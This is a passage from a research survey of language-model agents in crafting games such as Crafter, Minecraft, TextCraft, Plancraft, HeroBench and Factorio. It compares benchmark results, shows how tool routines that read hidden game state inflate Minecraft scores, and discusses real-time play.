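*Mars*, the set of altered Crafter worlds by Tang and colleagues, helps to separate recall from reasoning. Besides the dependencies described earlier, *Mars* can change where terrain appears and how the player stays alive, and can combine these changes in one world. GPT-4's return fell when the dependencies changed, while skilled human players, after a few games of learning, did better in the altered worlds than Hafner's players did in the ordinary game. The altered worlds were therefore not too hard for a player who learns from experience, though the two groups of human players had practised differently.

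GPT-4's performance in ordinary Crafter therefore depended partly on prior knowledge of the rules. In the altered world, it did far worse with the ordinary rules in its instructions than without them, even though it could observe its actions failing.

*WALL-E 2.0* (2025) presents a later agent for *Mars*. The agent builds up explicit rules, a knowledge graph and a scene graph, and checks each action that the language model proposes against them and the current state of the game before carrying it out. If the rules and graphs are accurate, the check can catch an action that would make sense in Minecraft but not in *Mars*. The paper does not show how much worse an unaided 2026 model would do when the rules change, and the published comparison of ordinary and altered worlds still uses GPT-4.

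Knowing the rules isn't enough, since supplying them barely helped GPT-4 in ordinary Crafter. Paglieri and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and behaviour in NetHack, another game in BALROG. Models that could explain, in a separate conversation, that eating rotten food can be fatal still died from eating it. AutoMem's results fit this pattern. Its harness supplied the recipes, but it also turned them into advice for the current moment, such as which resource to gather next, and refused actions that couldn't work. Qwen2.5-32B's score nearly doubled with these changes, although the model was the same.

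In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 5, 10 and 50 million parameters, with no general knowledge, from scratch on records of Qwen3.8-27B playing Crafter through text. Qwen3.8-27B is more than 500 times the size of the largest of the three. The records contained its written reasoning as well as its actions, so the small models learned to reason in words and then act.

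The small models averaged 3.1 to 3.5 achievements per game with the smallest set of records and 8.6 to 8.7 with the largest, which held 85,074 decisions from 384 worlds. The model with 5 million parameters did about as well as the one with 50 million.

Sorokin and colleagues then took a 5-million-parameter model that had learned from about 21,000 decisions and trained it further in the game with PPO. After four to six million steps it passed its teacher's average of 12 achievements, and it later reached 14.3, or 65% of the achievements. Gemini 3 Pro scores 57.3% on the BALROG leaderboard, but the comparison is loose because the small model's figure comes from games it played during training.

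*ZeroHero* shows that Crafter requires little general knowledge or model capacity once an agent has examples and millions of steps of practice. It doesn't show that a model can work out the technology tree from scratch, because the small model, though never trained on Minecraft guides, learned the recipes from a teacher that may well have recalled them from its own training data. When a language model scores 55% without any practice, part of that score may come from text about Minecraft in its training data.

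## Planning tests that hand the agent the recipes

A Crafter agent that never makes an iron pickaxe may have planned badly, but it may also have failed to find iron, misread the map or died at night. Researchers can rule out most of these explanations by listing the recipes, putting the materials within reach and removing the monsters. The agent still has to plan over the technology tree, working out which items it needs, how many of each, and in what order to make them. By contrast, MineExplorer leaves the prerequisites unstated and puts the agent in a full Minecraft world.

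Four tests follow this approach to different degrees. TextCraft comes closest to testing planning alone. Plancraft adds the layout of a crafting grid, HeroBench adds the arithmetic of combat, and the Factorio Learning Environment requires the agent to build a working factory.

### TextCraft

TextCraft has three commands: "get" fetches a raw material, "craft" makes an item from named ingredients, and "inventory" lists what the agent is holding. Prasad, Koller and colleagues built it from Minecraft's crafting-table recipes in *ADaPT* (2023). Any item without a recipe counts as a raw material, which the agent can fetch in any quantity. Each task names a target item and lists the recipes for the target and its ingredients, mixed with up to ten distractors, real recipes that the agent doesn't need. According to *AgentGym* (2024), the game has 544 possible target items, and the agent earns a reward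 only for the finished target.

*ReGAL* (2024) prints part of a task in which the agent has to craft a beehive. The list includes these recipes:

- 4 oak planks from 1 oak log
- 1 honeycomb block from 4 honeycombs
- 1 beehive from 6 planks and 3 honeycombs
- 1 white bed from 3 white wool and 3 planks

Working back from the beehive, the agent needs six planks and three honeycombs. Honeycomb has no recipe, so the agent can fetch it. Planks have a recipe that makes four from each log, so the agent needs two logs and will have two planks left over. The solution takes five commands: get two oak logs, craft oak planks twice, get three honeycombs and craft the beehive. The honeycomb block and the bed are distractors that share ingredients with the beehive. The beehive recipe also lists "planks" in general, while the agent has to name a particular kind. According to the instructions printed in *AgentGym-RL*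 (2025), a specific type, such as dark oak planks, will do.

The beehive has a depth of 2, because TextCraft counts only the crafting steps in the longest chain. GPT-3.5 with ReAct succeeded in only 27% of depth-2 tasks and 2% of depth-3 tasks. Prasad and colleagues then let the model attempt the whole task first and split it into smaller tasks only when it reported failure, repeating the process for any part that failed. This raised the rates to 78% and 39%. In *THREAD* (2024), GPT-3.5 scored from 20.5% to 93.5% overall, depending on the method used.

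Recent work has concentrated on training small models. *BiPACE* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares several training methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5. In GRPO, a common method, the model attempts the same task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. The BiPACE method also compares single steps, grouping moments that the model represents similarly and reinforcing the actions that turned out better than their group's average.

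| Model | Training | All tasks | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 4.2% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | GRPO | 43.8% | 59.5% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | BiPACE | 65.1% | 84.9% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 6.8% | 7.9% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GRPO | 76.5% | 90.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | BiPACE | 91.1% | 95.7% | 87.4% |

Given every recipe in its instructions, the 7B model failed more than 90% of tasks before training and fewer than 10% after. The trained results are somewhat inflated because they are the highest success rates reached at any point in training, and one of them, 87.4%, varies by 13 points between runs. The trained models may also have memorised some recipes, since all the tasks come from the same game.

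Results from different papers are hard to compare. In *Multi²* (Park and Kwon, 2026), most agents had a single attempt per task, and GRPO reached 3.5% with a 3B model. Wang and colleagues got 43.8% from the same method with a model half that size. Park and Kwon's own system trains one copy of the model to set sub-goals and another to carry them out. It reached 28.5% with Qwen2.5 3B and 44.5% with Mistral 7B, the best results for those models in their comparison. *Agent-Omit* (Ning, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trained 8B model is about as accurate as much larger models, including o3, across five test suites, one of which is TextCraft. Good performance on TextCraft therefore seems to depend more on training than on model size.

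TextCraft can't fully separate planning from recall because its items come from Minecraft. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes a variant, TextCraft-Synth, that gives the items invented names such as "m5_i3". The agent looks up each recipe with a separate command, so knowledge of Minecraft doesn't help.

### Plancraft

A single TextCraft command turns ingredients into an item. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) makes the agent lay out the ingredients itself, as a Minecraft player does. The crafting window has 46 slots: nine in a three-by-three grid, one for the output and 36 for storage. The agent can move a chosen number of items from one slot to another, or smelt them. When the items on the grid match a recipe, the product appears in the output slot, and the agent has to move it into storage. Positions matter in many recipes; a diorite wall, for example, takes six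 pieces of diorite in two full rows. The agent starts with a fixed inventory that includes 4, 8 or 16 items it doesn't need, and the game ends after 30 steps.

Plancraft can present the inventory as text or as a picture. The models that took the pictures as direct input solved at most 2% of the tasks, so only the text version tests planning separately from vision.

Dagan and colleagues also wrote a planning program as a yardstick. It searches through sequences of recipes for the shortest one that leads to the target, then translates each recipe into moves and smelts. They kept only the solvable tasks that the program could finish within 30 steps. They then measured how much longer an agent's successful plans were:

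AE = (1/N) Σ (Pᵢ − Pᵢᵉ)

Here N is the number of tasks the agent solved, Pᵢ is the number of actions it took on task i, and Pᵢᵉ is the number the program took. An AE of 4 means four extra actions per solved task. The program doesn't always find the shortest plan, because it works out the actions for one recipe at a time and never smelts several items at once. An agent could therefore use fewer actions than the program and get a negative AE.

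In the basic version, the agent must already know the recipes. Dagan and colleagues then added optional actions one by one, including a search that returns the exact recipe for any item. The table shows how Llama 3.3 70B performed.

| Actions available | Easy | Medium | Hard | All solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move and smelt | 38% | 12% | 0% | 18% |
| Also write down thoughts | 45% | 30% | 2% | 26% |
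| Also search for recipes | 91% | 83% | 31% | 67% |
| Also declare a task impossible | 88% | 82% | 30% | 65% |

The recipe search raised the success rate by 41 points, whereas GPT-4 barely improved when Tang and colleagues gave it Crafter's rules. Crafter has only a handful of recipes, while Plancraft has hundreds, many with exact positions, so a model can get far more wrong. Even with the search, Llama 3.3 70B failed about 70% of the hard tasks. It solved every task that needed just smelting, but only 42% of those that combined different types of recipe.

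Training on 1,145 of the program's solutions improved a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, from 4% to 40%. Its successful plans were on average only 0.14 actions longer than the program's, while Llama 3.3 70B with the search took about four extra actions. Dagan and colleagues also gave the trained model the search, but the model almost never used it and so gained almost nothing.

### Tasks with no solution

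In 17% of Plancraft's tasks, the target cannot be made because a key material is missing from the inventory. The agent passes these tasks only by declaring them impossible, which ends the game. Dagan and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 if the agent identifies exactly the impossible tasks and falls with each missed case or false alarm. An agent that declared every task impossible would score 0.29.

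Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71 with the recipe search and 0.45 without it. This is expected, since identifying a missing ingredient requires the recipe. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.32, barely better than always giving up, and gave up on about 85% of tasks. Its success rate on the solvable tasks fell from 22% to 12%. On one solvable task, it looked up the correct recipe and had the only ingredient it needed, but still declared the task impossible. GPT-4o mini and the other small models also gave up too readily. The version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the program's solutions never gave up, because none of its training examples included giving up.

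### HeroBench

*HeroBench* (Anokhin, Khalikov and colleagues, 2025) adds a decision before crafting. In most tasks, the agent has to defeat a particular monster in a role-playing game and must first work out what equipment will be enough to win. Attacks can be fire, earth, water or air, and monsters resist each type to a different degree. In a simplified, invented example, a sword that deals 20 points of fire damage does only 10 to a monster that blocks half of all fire damage, so a water sword that deals 15 would be better if the monster doesn't resist water. The agent also has to account for its own health, the monster's attacks and items that increase damage by a percentage.

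The task generator looks for a set of equipment that lets the player win a fight, but only if no item is missing. It gives the player some of these items and leaves the rest for the agent to make, which can require mining, smelting, and defeating other monsters for materials. Some tasks have no fight and require only a crafted item. The agent receives the relevant recipes, locations and monster statistics in instructions of about 1,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text). The difficulty rating is the number of missing items plus a crafting cost for each.

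The model writes the whole plan at once as a Python program and may use loops only to repeat gathering or fighting. A simulator then runs the program, and the model gets no feedback along the way and can't correct a mistake. The plan succeeds if the player defeats the monster or makes the item, and a separate progress score gives partial credit for useful steps. Fights and material drops involve no luck in these tests, so the result depends only on the plan.

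Anokhin and colleagues tested 180 tasks, 20 at each of nine difficulty levels. They then made harder versions of the hardest level. In one, the player starts without the mining and crafting skills it needs and has to build them up. Another also adds decoys, which are strong items that look useful but require an unobtainable ingredient.

| Model | All 180 tasks | Hardest 20 tasks | With skills to build up | With skills and decoys |
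|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 91.7% | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 83.9% | 55% | 15% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| o3 | 60.6% | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with reasoning | 44.4% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

One task makes a difference of five points in the last three columns, so the decoys had no clear effect on success. The need to build up skills clearly hurt GPT-5. Models that reason at length before they answer did much better than the rest. Without such reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.2% of the tasks and GPT-4.1, the best model in that group, solved 31.7%. GPT-4.1 averaged a progress score of 73.7 out of 100, so it completed much of the work even in many of the plans that failed. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

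The stronger models failed mostly because they chose the wrong equipment. In more than half of the tasks that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed, this was their only mistake. Weaker models usually chose the wrong equipment and also made mistakes carrying out the plan, such as gathering too little ore or going to the wrong location. Some failed before the game began. This happened most often to GPT-OSS-120B, which wrote unusable code in 40.6% of tasks.

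Splitting the work among agents helped a small model in one system but not in another. GPT-4.1 mini alone solved 45% of the tasks at difficulty level 2 and 15% at level 3. It solved 65% and 60% in a system where one agent broke the task into steps and another checked them. A more elaborate system with additional specialist agents did worse than the model alone, solving 35% and 10%.

### Factorio Learning Environment

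Factorio is a commercial game in which players build automated factories, so making an item once isn't enough. The player sets up and powers drills, furnaces and assembling machines, and connects them so that they keep producing. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) lets language models play by writing short Python programs. Each program can call functions that inspect or change the world, and the model reads the output and any error messages before writing the next program. One function finds the nearest ore, so the model doesn't have to search for it.

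The structured mode, called lab play, has 24 tasks, each with a different product to make. Iron ore needs at most two machines, while the most advanced science pack needs close to 100. The agent starts with all the machines it needs and all the research complete. It has 128 steps to build a factory that produces 16 items, or 250 units of a fluid such as petroleum gas, in 60 seconds of game time.

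Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, completing seven of the 24 tasks, with an average success rate of 21.9% over four runs of each. GPT-4o averaged 16.6%, DeepSeek-V3 15.1% and GPT-4o mini 5.2%. The models could usually start simple production lines but had trouble extending them. They put machines too close together, left no room for connections, or broke a working section. When a factory produced too little, they tended to check whether each machine was running and overlook how the machines were connected. GPT-4o once repeated the same faulty command for 78 steps in a row, although it got the same error message every time.

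In open play, the agent has 5,000 steps to build the largest factory it can on a newly generated map. Its production score is the total value of everything the factory makes, and items with longer production chains are worth more. Unlike a Crafter score, it has no maximum. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a median score of 293,206, over five times Llama 3.3 70B's 54,998. Their milestone counts were much closer, at 28 and 26, because a milestone counts only the first time the agent makes a kind of item or completes a piece of research. Claude was the only model that consistently spent resources on research. Around step 3,000 it began to use electric drills, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Gemini 2.0 Flash made over 300 wooden chests by hand within about 100 steps.

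These models date from 2024 and early 2025, several generations ago, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do. There is no formal human baseline, although Hopkins and colleagues did better than the models when they played for the same amount of game time.

### Planning without exploration

In all four tests, success falls as the tasks get more complex, even where the agent has no map to search and no monsters to escape, so a long technology tree is hard partly because of the planning itself. Training or longer reasoning makes this planning much easier. A trained 7B model solves most of TextCraft's depth-3 tasks, and in 2025 Grok 4 solved nine out of ten HeroBench tasks in a single attempt. A strong model that knows Crafter's recipes can therefore probably put the ten achievements that lead to a diamond in the right order, and its main obstacle is probably something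 else.

The remaining failures often come from decisions that a technology tree doesn't represent, such as which sword will beat a given monster, where to put six pieces of diorite, or how much space to leave between two machines. Dagan and colleagues' results on impossible tasks point to another gap, since many models can follow a recipe but can't judge when it won't work.

These tests also leave out much of what makes Crafter difficult. TextCraft's raw materials are unlimited, so the agent isn't penalized for gathering too much. In TextCraft and Plancraft, no hunger, nightfall or attack interrupts a plan, and the agent doesn't have to remember the way back to its crafting table. The results also don't show how much of a low Crafter score is due to exploration, because the researchers tested different models on different tasks. Measuring that would require running the same model in several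 versions of Crafter, such as one with the whole map visible and one without monsters.

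## When the agent's tools can see what the agent cannot

The recipe tests leave out the search for materials on purpose. Many Minecraft agents also skip much of it, even in tests where finding things looks like part of the task. In these systems, the language model writes a short program instead of pressing keys. The program calls ready-made routines, or tools, such as "mine this block", which picks a block, walks the player there and digs it out. Most of these systems rely on PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, an open JavaScript library for controlling a Minecraft character, whose feature list includes "Milliseconds to find any block".

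### Voyager and its skill library

The best-known agent of this kind is *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 proposes a task, such as making a stone shovel, that suits the player's position, possessions and past successes. It then writes a program for the task and runs it in the game. If the program fails, GPT-4 revises it using the error messages and the game's feedback, up to four times. A separate call to GPT-4 judges whether the task is complete. Programs that pass go into a skill library with a short description. For each new task, the system retrieves the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 can call or build on.

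Voyager obtained 63 different items in 160 rounds of writing programs, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. The table shows the average number of rounds each agent needed to reach each level of Minecraft's technology tree, over three runs.

| Agent | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (one run of three) |
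| Voyager without the skill library | 7 | 9 | 29 | Never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | Never |
| ReAct and Reflexion | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Three runs are too few to show that the skill library helped Voyager reach any level of the tree. At every level below diamond, the versions with and without the library differed by less than the spread between runs, and only one run reached diamond. The library's benefit is clearer in a second experiment, where the agent started in a new world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, Voyager made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts, averaging 19 rounds. Without it, Voyager succeeded in two of the three attempts, averaging 36 rounds.

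### One call to a buried diamond

A Minecraft server sends the player's client, the program that runs the game on the player's computer, every nearby block, including those inside solid rock. An ordinary client draws only the surfaces in view, so a person can't see an ore until they dig to it or find it in a cave wall. A Mineflayer program can read all the block data the server sent.

Wang and colleagues print the code of Voyager's mining routine, and it shows what happens when a player with an iron pickaxe stands 20 blocks from a diamond ore that is buried in stone:

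1. GPT-4 writes a call to the routine with the name of the block, diamond ore, and the number it wants.
2. The routine searches the loaded state for blocks with that name within 32 blocks of the player. It doesn't check whether anything stands in the way.
3. The routine passes the ore's position to another function, which plans a route there and collects the ore.
4. The diamond appears in the inventory and counts as progress.

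Voyager's instructions tell GPT-4 never to search farther than 32 blocks and add "Do not cheat", but the rule doesn't exclude blocks hidden behind walls. A sphere with a radius of 32 blocks holds about 137,000 blocks, and a player in a tunnel can see a tiny fraction of them. The example program for exploring digs downward until there is iron ore within 32 blocks, whether or not the player could see it.

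The agent still needs the iron pickaxe, so its progress is good evidence that it can plan and write working programs, but not that it can find a diamond. Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen because Voyager relies on Mineflayer, and said that they weren't trying to solve three-dimensional perception. But searching for ore is a separate problem from perception, since even a player with perfect eyesight has to decide where to dig.

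### Evidence closure

To measure how much this matters, Yi, Zhang and colleagues built *EviCraft*, which runs the same agent in the same worlds with and without access to hidden blocks. They distinguish three places where facts about the world can enter an agent system:

- **Input:** the description or picture that the model receives without asking.
- **Queries:** the answers when the model asks about its surroundings.
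- **Tools:** whatever a routine reads while it runs, and whatever it reports back.

Several earlier systems restricted the model's input, and MP5 restricted the queries too. But Yi and colleagues read the released code of five tool-based systems and found that all five still let their tools choose targets from the game's hidden state. Two of them, ADAM and MineLand, limited what the model sees but kept Mineflayer's search function inside their routines.

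The researchers call a system evidence-closed if each of its decisions depends on the world only through evidence the agent holds. These decisions include the model's own and a routine's choice of target or route. So if two worlds have given the agent the same evidence so far, the agent must behave the same way in both, apart from chance. The rule applies only to decisions, so an agent can still fall into lava it hasn't seen.

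The agent's evidence depends on the regime. In the perception-grounded regime, the software casts rays in all directions from the player's eye, up to 64 blocks, and records the first solid surface each ray meets. The agent also learns about blocks it touches, breaks or places. It forgets a block it hasn't seen for 20 seconds. The loaded-state regime imitates Mineflayer and gives the agent data on every block and creature within about 64 blocks horizontally, at any height.

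Voyager relies on an instruction not to cheat, which a model can ignore. In *EviCraft*, the agent runs as a separate program that can reach the game only through a fixed set of calls, and those calls return only recorded facts. The restriction therefore holds whatever code the model writes.

### Testing for leaks with paired worlds

Yi and colleagues checked the restriction using pairs of worlds that differ in a single fact the agent shouldn't know. A fixed script, with no language model, made the same calls in both worlds.

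In one pair of worlds, diamond ore lay behind a cobblestone wall, in a different place in each world. In the perception-grounded regime, the script found no ore and mined nothing in either world. When the player had visited the ore first, the same script call mined it. In the loaded-state regime, the script mined the ore every time.

Other pairs changed something after the player had seen it. The player saw a sheep, a wall went up, and in one of the two worlds the sheep moved six blocks away behind the wall. With perception-grounded knowledge, the player walked to the sheep's old position in both worlds and failed to shear the sheep that had moved. With loaded state, it walked straight to the new position. Every scripted case had the outcome the researchers had fixed in advance.

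### The tasks and the scoring

In the main task, called Survival, the agent has one hour of game time to get as far as it can towards activating the End portal. Its 22 milestones are worth from 10 points for a log to 300 for the active portal. An iron pickaxe is worth 130, a diamond 150, obsidian 180 and entering the Nether 210. The score is the value of the highest milestone reached, not the sum, so an average near 140 means a typical run ends between the iron pickaxe and the diamond. Crafter also happens to have 22 achievements, but many of them lie off the path to the diamond, while *EviCraft*'s milestones form a single line of progress.

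A second measure averages the score over the hour and divides it by 300:

nAUC = (1 / (300 × T)) ∫ S(t) dt

Here S(t) is the score at time t, and T is the length of the run. An agent that holds a stone pickaxe (70 points) for the first half of the hour and a diamond for the second half gets 110 / 300, or 0.37. Finding the diamond earlier would raise this result but leave the final score the same.

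The other task, Discovery, gives the agent two hours to obtain as many different types of item as possible in any order. An agent that can't find diamonds can keep collecting other things, whereas in Survival it is stuck.

Yi and colleagues tested six language models using the same harness in ten worlds, with five runs per world in each regime. For each world, they subtracted the average score in one regime from the average in the other, then averaged the ten differences, so a world's difficulty affects both regimes equally. The game pauses while the model generates its response.

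| Model | Survival, sight only | Survival, loaded state | Discovery, sight only | Discovery, loaded state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154.4 | 198.0 | 136.8 | 171.9 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 139.6 | 176.8 | 118.7 | 132.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 137.8 | 177.8 | 93.8 | 113.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136.4 | 168.6 | 69.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122.0 | 157.8 | 54.5 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46.2 | 56.2 | 19.4 | 18.8 |

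Access to hidden blocks raised scores more than using a better model did. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six models, led the three mid-sized "Flash" models by 15 to 18 points when all four were limited to sight. But each Flash model with loaded state beat Kimi without it by 14 to 23 points. A ranking that mixes agents with different tools could therefore put a weaker model first.

The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, gained only 10 points in Survival, which could be chance. It rarely got far enough along the technology tree for knowing a diamond's position to help.

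### Where the agents get stuck

When limited to sight, the Flash models made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs but reached the diamond in only 32% to 40% and obsidian in at most 4%. With access to loaded state, they reached the diamond in 76% to 94%. The median run had an iron pickaxe with more than 43 minutes left, so they weren't short of time. Using sight alone, Kimi reached the diamond in 72% of runs but usually stalled at obsidian, the next hidden resource, which it got in 12%. It never entered the Nether. With loaded state, it got obsidian in 82% of runs and entered the Nether in 52%.

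The researchers couldn't tell from a full run whether an agent struggled with a stage or reached it late and badly equipped, so they split the progression into eleven stages and gave DeepSeek v4.1 Flash the supplies it needed at the start of each. It made 30 attempts per stage in each regime. In the five stages where nothing was hidden, such as making a furnace or building a portal from supplied obsidian, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with sight only and 149 of 150 with loaded state. The table shows the other six stages.

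| Stage | Successes out of 30, sight only | Successes out of 30, loaded state |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 15 | 30 |
| Diamond pickaxe | 11 | 30 |
| Ten pieces of obsidian | 8 | 19 |
| Find a Nether fortress | 7 | 23 |
| Blaze powder, starting in a fortress | 2 | 7 |
| End portal | 0 | 23 |

Of these six stages, only blaze powder is difficult mainly because of combat. The agent starts in the fortress and has to kill blazes, monsters that throw fireballs, and it died in every failed attempt. In the five search stages, most failures with sight only were timeouts, though 19 of the 30 attempts to find a fortress ended in death, perhaps because longer searches expose the agent to danger for longer.

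Thirty human volunteers also tried the diamond stage. They had the same tools and sight-limited knowledge as the agent, but saw that knowledge as a three-dimensional scene instead of a list. Without a practice run, they succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, twice the agent's rate. So a player can find a diamond in the time allowed with this limited knowledge, although the clearer display may account for part of the human advantage.

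### What closes the gap

The two regimes differ in more than visibility, because loaded state also covers a larger area and isn't subject to forgetting. Yi and colleagues changed these features one at a time and compared the results with the share of the gap that each change closed:

R = (Y − Y_sight) / (Y_loaded − Y_sight)

Y is the average Survival score after the change, and the other two terms are the scores in the ordinary regimes. R is 0 if the change doesn't affect the score and 1 if it raises the score as much as full access to loaded state does. The table gives DeepSeek v4.1 Flash's results.

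| What the agent system can read | Survival score | Runs that reached the diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Sight only | 139.6 | 32% |
| Sight only, within a 110-degree cone in front of the player | 126.8 | 10% |
| Sight only, with no forgetting of blocks | 140.6 | 38% |
| Sight only, with two hours instead of one | 147.0 | 46% |
| Sight for the model, loaded state inside the tools | 165.6 | 80% |
| Sight that passes through walls | 174.2 | 86% |
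| Loaded state | 176.8 | 90% |
| Loaded state, with half the range | 178.8 | 92% |

Removing only the line-of-sight test closed 93% of the gap for DeepSeek and 96% for GLM 5.3 Flash. Better memory and extra time hardly helped. After two hours, the sight-limited agent was still about 30 points behind the agent that had used loaded state for one hour. Limiting loaded state to 32 blocks, the distance in Voyager's instructions, preserved 98% of the gap, so Voyager's rule against cheating would have removed almost none of the advantage.

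The row with loaded state only inside the tools matters most for earlier research, because it resembles systems that carefully limit what the model reads. In this condition, DeepSeek recovered 70% of the gap (range about 48% to 92%) and GLM recovered 98% (about 81% to 121%). These estimates are uncertain, but most of the leak probably remains after a designer has cleaned up the input and the queries.

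One routine, which digs a tunnel until it reaches a requested type of block, accounts for much of DeepSeek's recovery. In 737 of 851 calls, it gave the agent the position of a target before breaking any blocks. Restricting that one lookup to blocks the agent had seen reduced the share recovered from 70% to 48%.

The Discovery results fit the same explanation. For the five larger models, loaded state increased the number of item types that depend on underground or Nether materials by 27% to 93%, and the number that depend on creatures or loot by 52% to 69%. The number that drop from ordinary surface blocks rose by only 7% to 15%. Discovery also shows differences between models that Survival does not. The three Flash models finished within about three points of each other in Survival with sight only, but in Discovery they ranged from 69 to 119 item types. The difference came mostly from items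 they crafted out of surface materials, for which skill at searching matters little.

The agents failed even though their instructions gave the depths at which ores occur and recommended branch mining, a standard way of digging parallel tunnels to expose as much rock as possible. With sight only, they dug blindly several times as often as with loaded state, and their median attempt at the diamond stage covered 163 blocks rather than 66. They tried to search but searched badly or ran out of time or lives.

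### Limits of the experiment

The perception-grounded regime gives the agent better sight than an ordinary camera would. The agent sees in every direction at once, even in the dark, and never mistakes one block for another. The test with a 110-degree cone suggests that more realistic sight would widen the gap, so *EviCraft* probably understates the advantage that hidden information gives over an agent with an ordinary camera. The simulated vision could have missed ores in plain view, but in a check against a denser set of rays it recorded all 104 ores that came into view within 32 blocks.

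Giving the agent a memory longer than 20 seconds didn't raise its score, so its poor searching probably isn't due to having a shorter memory than a person. Cutting the memory to four seconds lowered the score by about 14 points.

Most of the results come from one harness, but the effect doesn't depend on it. Loaded state added 44 to 55 points when DeepSeek played through a simpler harness that makes one tool call at a time, compared with 37 in the main experiment. Neither harness includes Voyager's self-chosen tasks or growing skill library, and a system with better search strategies might do better on sight alone. The isolated stages use a single world, and only two models attempted them. Mineflayer agents can't run in *EviCraft* without changes, so nobody has measured how much Voyager itself would lose.

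### Which earlier results this affects

The problem applies to any score that is meant to include finding things but comes from an agent whose tools search the loaded state, such as Voyager and the systems built on its routines. The Minecraft tasks in *Orak* (2025), a collection of games for testing language models, run on Mineflayer and ask for eight items, from a crafting table to a diamond pickaxe and a Nether portal. The early items need only surface materials, so their scores are probably little affected.

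Giving the model images doesn't solve the problem if a Mineflayer routine still finds the target. *VoyagerVision* (2025) adds images to Voyager but still controls the character through Mineflayer. In *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (2025), the agent sees a first-person image, but its "mine" action calls a Mineflayer mining routine. The researchers also tested an agent in MineRL, where they had to change how often resources appear, which they didn't need to do with Mineflayer because its routines were good enough at gathering.

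The run in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* is also affected, as the researchers acknowledge. Mineflayer gave the agents the positions of blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, including the phase of its behaviour. The agents still had to find the End portal themselves. One threw two eyes of ender, which fly towards the nearest stronghold, and calculated where their paths crossed. Its estimate, 1.3 kilometres from the team's village, was 43 metres off. Nobody has measured how much knowing the positions of hidden blocks helped elsewhere, but the run remains strong evidence that a team of agents can plan and recover from mistakes for 27 hours.

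Some newer projects remove the ready-made routines. *OpenKAGE* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents only Mineflayer's basic commands, such as walking, digging and placing, so they must write their own programs for gathering and smelting. Groups of three agents, each in its own world, share what they learn. In runs of 30 game days, groups obtained obsidian with each of four language models and entered the Nether with three of them. A version of Voyager rebuilt for the same interface did neither. The comparison also changes the model and the game's difficulty, so it doesn't show how much the original Voyager relied on its routines. Removing the routines keeps hidden information from agents only if their own programs can't search the loaded state. *LiveCraft* reports separate settings for tools that reveal hidden objects and tools that approximate what an ordinary player can do.

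Agents that choose their movements from the screen have no such routine, so results from MineRL, VPT and the Dreamer agents aren't affected. Neither are results from JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1, in which a language model plans and a trained network searches using images. Finding a diamond counts as the same milestone for these agents and for tool-based ones, but only the agents playing from the screen have to find the ore from what they can see.

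## Playing from the screen while the game keeps running

Most game agents play on a turn-based clock, according to *AutoPILOT* (2026), so they can take as long as they like to choose an action. Crafter waits for each action, and *EviCraft* pauses Minecraft while the model writes its response. Human players don't get this extra time. In real time, the game keeps running while the model thinks, so night falls, zombies approach, and an action that made sense when the model looked at the screen can come too late.

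### What a slow answer costs

The effect of slow answers is easiest to see in short games. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, described six simple games, including Snake and Tetris, to models in text. While a model is answering, the game continues under the model's previous command. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the description. The answer took 824 milliseconds, but the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so it went another cell down before turning and hit a deadly decoy.

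Jev, which only picks from a list of possible actions, answers in about half a second. GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model, needed about 19 seconds per answer. GPT-6.1 Sol did better than Jev in five of the six games when the games paused. When the games kept running, Jev averaged 13.5 points out of 100 and GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.5.

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested agents at several game speeds on 100 short games played through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. At its highest reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% at a quarter of that speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 75% when the game paused. At low effort, it passed 8% at normal speed and 58% when the game paused, so longer thinking helped mainly when the game was paused.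 Letting the model write code raised its pass rate at normal speed to 31%, because its scripts could find the moving keys and click them within 200 milliseconds, without waiting for the model.

A model's speed also depends on the servers it runs on. To take them out of the comparison, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, used a third clock that charges game time for the length of the model's output:

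Δt = n / κ

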